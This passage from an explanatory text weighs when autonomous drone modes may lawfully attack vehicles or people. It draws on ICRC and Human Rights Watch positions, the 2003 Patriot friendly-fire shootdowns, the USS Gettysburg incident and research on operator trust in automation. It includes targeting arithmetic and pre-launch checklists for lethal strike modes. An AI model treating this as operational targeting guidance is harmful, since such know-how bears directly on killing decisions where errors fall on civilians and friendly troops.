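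No formula can show whether 0.925 expected deaths is excessive. It might not be excessive if the tank is firing at a trench that holds 30 soldiers, but it probably would be if the tank has broken down and will still be there after the family leaves. A commander has to make that judgement for this tank and this house, and consider a different direction of attack, a warning or a delay.

Terminal guidance could make this strike safer than manual flight, because a pilot who loses the signal near the end may hit the house. The crew should still rule out terminal guidance if they have no idea who is inside the house and can wait, or if someone could walk out of the door after it is too late to abort. A search mode is unsuitable because the software may recognise the tank without accounting for the people next door.

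A unit should also check which incidents its safety record includes. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, points out that the 2023 US directive narrowed the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version covered force that damaged people or objects the operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 version covers force against people or objects that were not the intended targets. A defence official told campaigners that the aim was to broaden the definition, but read literally, the new wording would exclude a strike that hit the intended tank and also killed a family in a nearby house.

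### A pickup truck on a road used by both sides

Even a correct "pickup" label gives the crew almost no basis for deciding whether it may attack, because a truck's status depends on how people are using it at the time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again by the time of the strike.

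The operator needs current evidence about this particular truck, such as a mounted machine gun or an unbroken view of enemy fighters loading it with ammunition. Its direction of travel is weak evidence on a road that civilians also use. An operator who sees fighters get in also has to know whether civilians are riding with them. If the truck disappears under trees for a minute, the operator has to confirm that the pickup that comes out is the same one.

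An American strike in Syria shows how much people must still establish after software finds a vehicle. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Near the compound, the Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

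The Maven software did not choose or attack the target in the village of Barisha. It may have correctly detected a vehicle there. By Barakat's account, the fatal mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile, which the software's detection could not justify.

A drone that selects its own targets should never have "pickup" as a permitted type on such a road, because most of the trucks it marks may be civilian. The operator can use terminal guidance if they have current evidence of military use and know who is on board. Without that evidence, the crew should keep watching.

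### A person carrying a long object

The object a person is carrying might be a rifle, a shovel or a crutch. A sharper picture could show which it is, but identifying a rifle proves less than people often think. Farmers and police officers carry rifles too, and even a soldier may be walking forward to surrender.

Before attacking a person, the operator needs to know that the person belongs to the enemy's forces or is taking a direct part in the fighting, and is neither surrendering nor disabled by wounds. The evidence has to come from conduct and context, as when the operator sees the person leave an enemy firing position and shoot. If the operator can see only a human shape with a long object, the person counts as a civilian under Article 50.

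If civilians may be present, crews should never use a mode in which the drone picks people by their appearance. Terminal guidance onto an identified fighter has a different problem. If the drone accepts no commands in the last 20 seconds, the fighter has time to drop the rifle and raise both hands, but the crew can't call off the strike. Crews should use terminal guidance only if they can see the person and break off until very late in the approach. Otherwise they should steer by hand or not attack.

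### The case for never using autonomous modes against people

Critics of these weapons go further than judging each case separately. Their legal argument has five premises:

1. An attacker may strike a person only if that person is a combatant or is taking a direct part in the fighting, and is not surrendering, wounded or sick.
2. Whether this is true depends on conduct and intention, and it can change within seconds.
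3. A drone that selects its own targets matches people to a general profile of things that sensors can measure, such as shape, heat and movement. Its user does not know in advance whom it will strike or when.
4. The user must nevertheless be able to judge beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful.
5. In realistic fighting, limits on area and time cannot ensure that everyone who fits the profile will be a lawful target when the drone strikes.

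If all five are true, nobody can lawfully enable such a mode against people. The first two follow closely from the treaty, and the third describes how these systems work. The fourth is the ICRC's reading of the law. Sari, who thinks the machine must do part of the checking after launch, would not accept it in that form.

The fifth claim, about battlefields, is worded cautiously. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. A critic could cite the ground between two trench lines, which civilians left months ago, as a counterexample. Civilians would be rare there, but wounded soldiers lie there and others cross it to surrender. These soldiers are also protected, and a drone that recognises only a human shape could attack them.

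A significant risk in most cases does not by itself justify a ban in all cases. The ICRC also supports a ban because police and security forces might adopt such weapons, and because states and armed groups could modify or misuse them. It compares the weapons with anti-personnel mines, which it notes were first restricted and later prohibited by states. A flat rule is also easier for a tired crew to follow, because they don't have to decide whether today is one of the rare exceptions.

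Autonomous weapons also face a moral objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", according to AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Crimes of Dispassion* adds the historical concern that highly systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare and genocide.

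### What the ICRC and Human Rights Watch want to prohibit

The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would also ban those with unpredictable effects and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. Its legal adviser Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons. Countries are discussing rules of this kind in treaty talks.

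Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and any weapon that by its nature selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. It objects that the US directive allows autonomous weapons against people after a senior review, which officials can waive if there is an urgent military need.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a drone that only locks onto a target a person has already chosen. Its proposed ban would therefore not cover terminal guidance onto an identified soldier, although the ordinary duties still apply. The ban also would not protect a tank's crew from a drone that searches for tanks. The ICRC distinguishes tanks from people because a tank is much less likely to become protected before the strike.

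A ban on targeting people would not prevent every civilian death from these weapons. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the station and it selected its final target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching them. The account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined wreckage, including computing modules without antennas for remote control.

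The target profile in this case described an object rather than people. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that treating all fuel canisters as targets likely amounts to a war crime. A propane tank can be a military objective if an army depends on it, but its shape doesn't show whether one does. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would still have excluded this one.

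### Replies from supporters of precise autonomy

Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed weapons with suitable controls can make the use of force more ethical, and that bans would be counterproductive. Precision is a good argument for terminal guidance after a person has chosen a lawful target, but a weaker one for letting the drone choose the target.

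Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and they misidentify people. If a machine made fewer such mistakes in the same conditions, forbidding it could lead to more civilian deaths.

Heller charges that critics treat weapons as if they were people. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the moral objection is to a machine taking over a role that used to rest on human judgement, and that critics can hold it without believing that machines decide as people do. This answers Heller's charge, but not the practical question of which arrangement kills fewer civilians.

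Better information could reduce harm without removing the person from the decision. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that works to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian harm, but she also described a tension between acting quickly and checking thoroughly who is nearby. The magazine said the Israeli military reportedly used AI to generate targets in Gaza and raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The military has said that human analysts make the final call and that its decisions comply with the law.

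Total harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm per strike. Software could halve the average number of civilians killed in each strike, but if commanders then ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

### The Airwars analysis of Somalia

Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published an analysis in November 2026 of what happened after the US military introduced AI in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, dates Maven's arrival at a base there to December 2017. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The death counts are minimums. The figures in the first, second and last rows come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version in The Intercept.

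| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the true share had stayed the same and strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four.

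The US military disputed counts like these. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids. The article also described internal documents listing seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. An undercount would affect the comparison most if it differed between the two periods.

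The larger difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed, but the government loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI.

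The Pentagon also does not usually disclose which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. Maven may have had little influence on many of the strikes, since the first analysts to try it in Somalia soon stopped using it, and people still decided what to attack.

The analysis is therefore weak evidence that AI caused the deaths. It counts more strongly against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer, because Shabibi found no evidence of this in the period when supporters might have expected it. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without AI in similar places and under the same rules of engagement, and would count civilian harm the same way for both.

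### Ramos and the reliability of human judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time it failed. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

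The casualties were soldiers, but people make the same kind of mistake about civilians. The account is strong evidence that a trained person with several sources of information will not reliably identify a target. Those sources may also have been less independent than they seemed, because the radio messages had led everyone to expect the enemy and the snipers and gunners may have been looking at the same movement.

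An autonomous mode might not have prevented the mistake. If a crew had set a drone to attack armed people in that location, the Rangers would have matched that description. The drone's settings would have reflected the false belief that only the enemy was there, and nobody would have needed to reconsider it before the strike. Ramos thinks that AI which combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such AI would help the person who decides, which is consistent with Ramos's view that a machine should not decide alone in close ground combat. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as the open ocean.

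A pilot's account from the following year supports the opposite conclusion. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an Army convoy that came under fire as it entered an Afghan town. The rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the buildings where the gunmen were. Cantwell and a fellow pilot held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings, and the gunfire did not seem to be killing anyone in the convoy. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Besides recognising the gunmen, the pilots had to weigh the danger to the convoy against the danger to the town, and to know that help was near.

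Neither story includes an error rate. To find out which standard is safer, testers would have to test people alone, software alone and people using software on the same scenes. They would then count the civilians each would have attacked and the lawful targets each would have missed. The scenes would need to include surrendering soldiers, armed civilians and people who enter buildings. Ramos's mistake is a good reason to give operators better ways to discover their mistakes, but without results from such a trial, it does not justify letting a drone choose which people to attack.

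## When friendly forces may be present

The Rangers whom Ramos's platoon wounded in Khowst were armed soldiers in battle, so a rule against attacking civilians would not have protected them. Preventing friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, requires separate checks. Even software that perfectly separates tanks from tractors will mark a friendly tank, because it is correctly identified as a tank.

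Friendly troops often work close to the enemy and may drive straight towards the vehicles a drone is looking for. They move when they come under attack or see an opportunity, which is when they have the least time to report a new position. Scouts, medics and vehicles from a neighbouring unit may never have appeared on the drone operator's map.

### What a correct label leaves open

Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks and personnel carriers, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so software cannot identify a vehicle's side from its type alone.

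If both sides use the same vehicle, better recognition does not raise the share of marked objects that are real targets. The software is as likely to mark a friendly vehicle as an enemy one, so the detection rate *D* equals the false alarm rate *F*, and the two cancel out of the formula for that share, leaving only the base rate *B*. With six enemy carriers and two friendly ones in an area, 75% of the marks will be on enemy carriers, whether the software finds 60% of all carriers or 99%.

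To tell the sides apart, the crew needs evidence that differs between them. Painted symbols or coloured panels can help, but mud can cover them, a distant camera may not show them, and the enemy can copy them. Conduct is usually better evidence. A carrier that the operator has watched fire on friendly troops is probably hostile, whatever its model.

### Electronic identification

Military aircraft carry equipment for identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar crew sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile.

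Suppose 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy aircraft are in the area, and 3% of friendly transponders fail. On average, 0.6 friendly aircraft and the one enemy aircraft will not answer. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is then 1/1.6, or about 63%, and counting civilian aircraft would lower it.

Most small drones carry no equipment for requesting identification from friendly forces, and most trucks and foot soldiers carry none for replying to such a request. Crews rely instead on maps of friendly positions, which show where each unit was when it last reported.

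### Patriot and its automatic mode

The best-documented wartime case of crews supervising an automatic engagement mode is the US Army's use of Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system, not a drone. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors at them.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a form of supervised autonomous engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode's origins in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among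 friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This policy changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army gained confidence in it.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. Ground staff had checked the jet's transponder before the flight and found it working. On the way back, the crew confirmed that the transponder's switches were set correctly, and the pilot began to descend.

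A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew's screen showed the symbol for one coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at under ten seconds. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference.

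The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed it. The battery could check the encrypted IFF mode but had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if a power failure disabled the whole transponder, but the inquiry still counts their absence as a contributory factor.

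The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States. Its crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it was in automatic mode.

The British summary does not specify the engagement mode, but it describes the crew as launching the missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". The crew may have approved the shot or only declined to stop it, but in either case they accepted the computer's classification.

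An American investigation found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied but listed the rules among the causes.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

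Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and tracking the same aircraft.

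The tactical director, supervising the batteries from battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

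Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft, but gives no figure for how long the crew had. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considers unfair and based on hindsight.

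After the first shootdown, commanders added a safeguard that depended on everyone knowing what "ready" would do. With the batteries in automatic mode, an order to get ready would also make them fire.

### How two errors became 18% of engagements

The two shootdowns killed three people. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against real missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three in 12, because it includes an incident in which Patriot did not fire. In that incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy battery and attacked it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

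Patriot performed well against enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's two errors amount to one per 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005%. To keep friendly fire to 1% of engagements, it could have made only one such error in about 450,000 sorties. The measure is crude because some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none, but the low base rate of enemy missiles had the same effect as in the example of the road with 190 civilian vehicles.

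The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly". It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem, even though many training exercises had revealed it.

### What Hawley found about training

The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

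In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues read the investigation records, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that crews practised fixed routines and passed if they performed them correctly, so they had little preparation for situations that no routine covered. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

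Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon, because the crew cannot tell when to step in. Hawley therefore proposes longer, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust or question the system.

*Machine Failing* is less optimistic about training. It argues that even more experienced crews would probably not have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information. It traces the accidents to the way the Army and its contractor developed the software. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in training. Hawley, too, blames decisions made years earlier, so the two disagree mainly about how much a better crew could have done.

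The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have learned from any training that the jet's transponder was broken. Practice with false alarms might have led them to wait for the track to change, but waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile. In the F/A-18 shootdown, a tactical director who had the active mode in mind would have known that the order would cause a launch.

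### What the Army changed, and whether it lasted

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion. Friendly fire had killed three people, and commanders also lost the use of the weapon as a result.

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to question a classification. But it did not make training substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

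In an early test of the changes in 2006, the Army tried out new software and a new coordination centre meant to give commanders a better picture of the air battle. Hawley reports that friendly fire, and conditions likely to cause it, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had not reached its training goals beforehand, so the test cannot show how much of the problem the software caused. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests of upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

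Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had an average rank of 6.9. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, averaged 3.0. Most soldiers said they would not simply accept a firing recommendation, because the Army had emphasized the consequences. Highly experienced soldiers were less sure and warned against complacency.

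The warning had therefore survived for at least 16 years, but the knowledge needed to act on it is harder to pass on. Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, often on deployment. Some dismissed confusion about the active mode as a problem that training had solved, while others feared that it could still cause friendly fire. These are opinions, and the paper does not measure how often crews catch a wrong classification.

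### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea, although its captain decided to fire. Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the ship shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation found a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures.

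Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on the Gettysburg mistook the returning jet for one of those cruise missiles. The ship's missile turned towards the jet, whose pilot had at first assumed the missile was chasing a Houthi weapon, but nobody died.

The news site Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems had been breaking down an average of about 11 times a day, but the Navy did not blame a single hardware fault. In a statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, it cited too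 little joint training with the rest of the carrier's group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that crew members did not challenge the error strongly enough.

The case is good evidence that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. A person made the decision, but that person had poor information, and the team did not correct it.

### Cases involving drones

Forces can also misidentify drones. In February 2024, a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). A month earlier, an enemy drone had killed American troops at the Tower 22 base. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning US drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). If so,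 training crews only to hold fire when in doubt can also lead to deaths on their own side.

During an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones in March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was the suspected cause.

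In September 2026, a fallen Israeli explosive drone killed two reservists, although no one had misidentified them. They had switched off its remote control and were moving it away from other troops, according to Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026).

None of these cases involved a small drone selecting a friendly vehicle by itself. That is weak evidence that such strikes are rare, because few drones have yet selected their own targets and a drone that explodes may leave little for investigators to examine.

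### Which lessons apply to small drones

Much as in the F/A-18 case, drone crews who have lost track of the current setting can give an order that does more than they intend. Crews who have lost contact with headquarters are at similar risk because they may be the last to hear that a friendly unit has moved. Training that includes only enemy targets would leave a drone operator as badly prepared for a friendly vehicle as the Patriot crew was for the Tornado.

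Drone crews are usually under less time pressure than Patriot crews. A Patriot crew facing a real missile may die if it waits, but a drone crew attacking a parked carrier can often take another minute to make a radio call. This weakens the argument for trusting the machine because nobody has time to check, though the argument is somewhat stronger when friendly troops are under attack.

The numbers don't apply to drones either. Patriot's 18% figure comes from a setting with many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles, while a drone sent behind enemy lines may meet no friendly vehicles at all. The technical remedies also differ, because better transponders would have helped in 2003 but cannot protect an infantry squad that carries no transponder from a drone that cannot query one.

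### A friendly unit that has moved

Outdated information about positions caused friendly fire long before drones could choose targets. *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, examined a case from the 1991 Gulf War in which troops had outdated maps and outdated intelligence about the enemy, and coordination along the boundary between two corps had broken down. In March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines in An Nasiriyah after communications problems and a change in the battle plan. Investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004).

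A drone crew could face the same problem. Suppose scouts have reported two enemy carriers in a wood. The crew wants to send a drone that will search the wood for that type of carrier and attack the first one it finds. A friendly platoon has four carriers of the same model. The operator's map shows them at a farm 3 kilometres from the edge of the search area, but their position was last reported 25 minutes ago.

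The drone needs 4 minutes to arrive and the mode will be active for 5, so the report will be 34 minutes old when the mode ends. At 15 km/h across country, the platoon could have travelled 8.5 kilometres by then, so the operator cannot use the map to rule out that the platoon is in the wood.

The oldest position report that could rule it out is

*d*/*v* − *f* − *m*

where *d* is the platoon's distance from the search area, *v* is its greatest likely speed, *f* is the drone's flight time and *m* is the time the mode is active. Here that is 12 − 4 − 5, or 3 minutes at launch, with no margin for an error in the reported position. If the platoon can use a road at 40 km/h, it needs only 4.5 minutes to reach the wood, and no report can be fresh enough. The platoon would have to agree to stay where it is until the mode is off.

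Suppose there is a 30% chance that the platoon has entered the wood. If it has, four of the six carriers there are friendly. If the drone is equally likely to find any of the six first, the chance of a friendly-fire strike is 0.3 × 4/6, or 20%. Perfect recognition of the carriers would not lower this risk. A radio call that reduced the chance that the platoon is in the wood to 1% would bring the risk below 1%.

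If the platoon answers from the farm and agrees to stay there, the crew can go on to its other checks. If the platoon answers from the wood, the crew must not enable the search. The operator could still use terminal guidance against a particular carrier after watching it fire on friendly troops, provided the platoon confirms that all four of its vehicles are elsewhere. If nobody answers, the crew should assume that the platoon is in the wood.

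The platoon may be silent because the enemy carriers are attacking it, and its soldiers could die while the operator waits. That is a good reason to act quickly but a poor reason to use this mode, because a platoon under attack is more likely to have moved and to be close to the enemy. A drone that attacks the first matching carrier is therefore especially dangerous to it. An operator who can see which vehicles are firing on the platoon can attack one of them manually or with terminal guidance.

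### Checks before enabling the mode

The crew needs a satisfactory answer to every question below. A missing answer counts as a no.

| Question | What the crew needs |
|---|---|
| Who could reach the search area before the mode ends? | A list that includes neighbouring units, allies, scouts, medics and recovery crews |
| Where are they now? | A position report recent enough for the distance and speed, or an acknowledged agreement to stay out |
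| What shows that the target belongs to the enemy? | Evidence other than its type, such as hostile conduct or an unbroken view since it left an enemy position |
| Could a friendly vehicle match the target type? | If so, no search mode unless every such vehicle is confirmed to be outside the area |
| What is the system set to do now? | The active mode, and what the next command will cause, spoken aloud and confirmed by a second person |
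| Who can stop the attack? | A direct channel from friendly units to the crew, and a known last moment for an abort |

The channel for stopping an attack needs a short, agreed warning. The US Navy uses "Bittersweet" for suspected friendly fire, but Air Force Times reports that by the time commanders saw the Gettysburg's mistake coming, it was too late for the call to help. A drone that accepts no commands in its last 20 seconds creates the same problem. If the warning might arrive during those seconds, the crew has to determine whose vehicle the target is before the drone locks on.

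## Relying on the system too much or too little

A crew with a good checklist may still skip a check because the software has always been right before. Another crew may distrust machines and refuse to enable a mode that passes every check. To prevent either mistake, a unit has to know what its operators do with a system as well as what they think of it.

Trust is the operator's expectation that the system will do its job when the result is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, such as enabling a mode or accepting a label without looking at the vehicle. Trust and reliance often occur together, but an operator who distrusts the recognition software may still enable it because the link is failing and a commander wants the strike now.

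Appropriate reliance means using the system where it performs well enough and not using it where it doesn't. Automation bias includes the tendency to disregard evidence against a machine's output and the tendency to stop looking for such evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

### Trust that matches what the system can do

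Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to fully understand the system. A drone pilot cannot inspect the millions of numbers inside a neural network, so some trust is unavoidable. The aim is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities.

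They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator may accept the software's tracking but check its labels, or use terminal guidance but never a search mode. Trust should be just as specific. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them without ever accounting for nearby civilians.

The trust a task requires can also change during a mission. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, suggest that when a team trusts a robot less than the situation requires, it can take more control of the robot instead of trying to trust it more. A drone crew could do this by switching from a search mode to manual flight when the road below fills with cars.

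### Why agreement does not show that trust is warranted

Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers often measure both trust and reliance by counting how often people agree with a system. Agreement alone can be misleading.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 10 |
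| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 0 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 100 | 80 |

Both operators agree with the system 90% of the time, and the system is correct 90% of the time. Yet operator A makes no mistakes, while operator B would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything the system recommends.

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording whether each recommendation was correct. Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that such scoring assumes someone has asked the right question. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is hurt. Likewise, a crew may be right to trust software that identifies a tank but wrong to strike before the family next door has left.

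Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to performance is useful for well-defined problems. Identifying a vehicle as a tank is a well-defined problem, but deciding whether to enable an autonomous mode is only partly one, because the crew also has to judge how valuable the attack would be and whether to wait. Experiments on identification therefore cover only part of the operator's decision.

### The nine-country aircraft experiment

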